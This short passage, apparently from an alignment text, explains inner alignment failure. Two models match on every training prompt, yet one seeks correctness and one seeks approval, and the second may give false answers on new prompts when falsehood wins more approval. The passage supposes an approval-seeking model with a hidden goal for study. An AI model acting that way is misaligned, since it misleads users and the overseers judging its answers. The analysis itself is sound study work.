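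Inner alignment can fail even if $f$ is correct. Suppose one model aims to give correct answers and another aims to obtain approval, and both give identical answers to every prompt used in the inner and outer objectives. Both models then have the same $g$ and $f$, so both can be exact solutions. They may still behave differently on a new prompt where a false answer would win more approval. Adding such prompts to the outer objective would distinguish the two models, but only if the designer thought of them and the people judging the answers could tell which were false.
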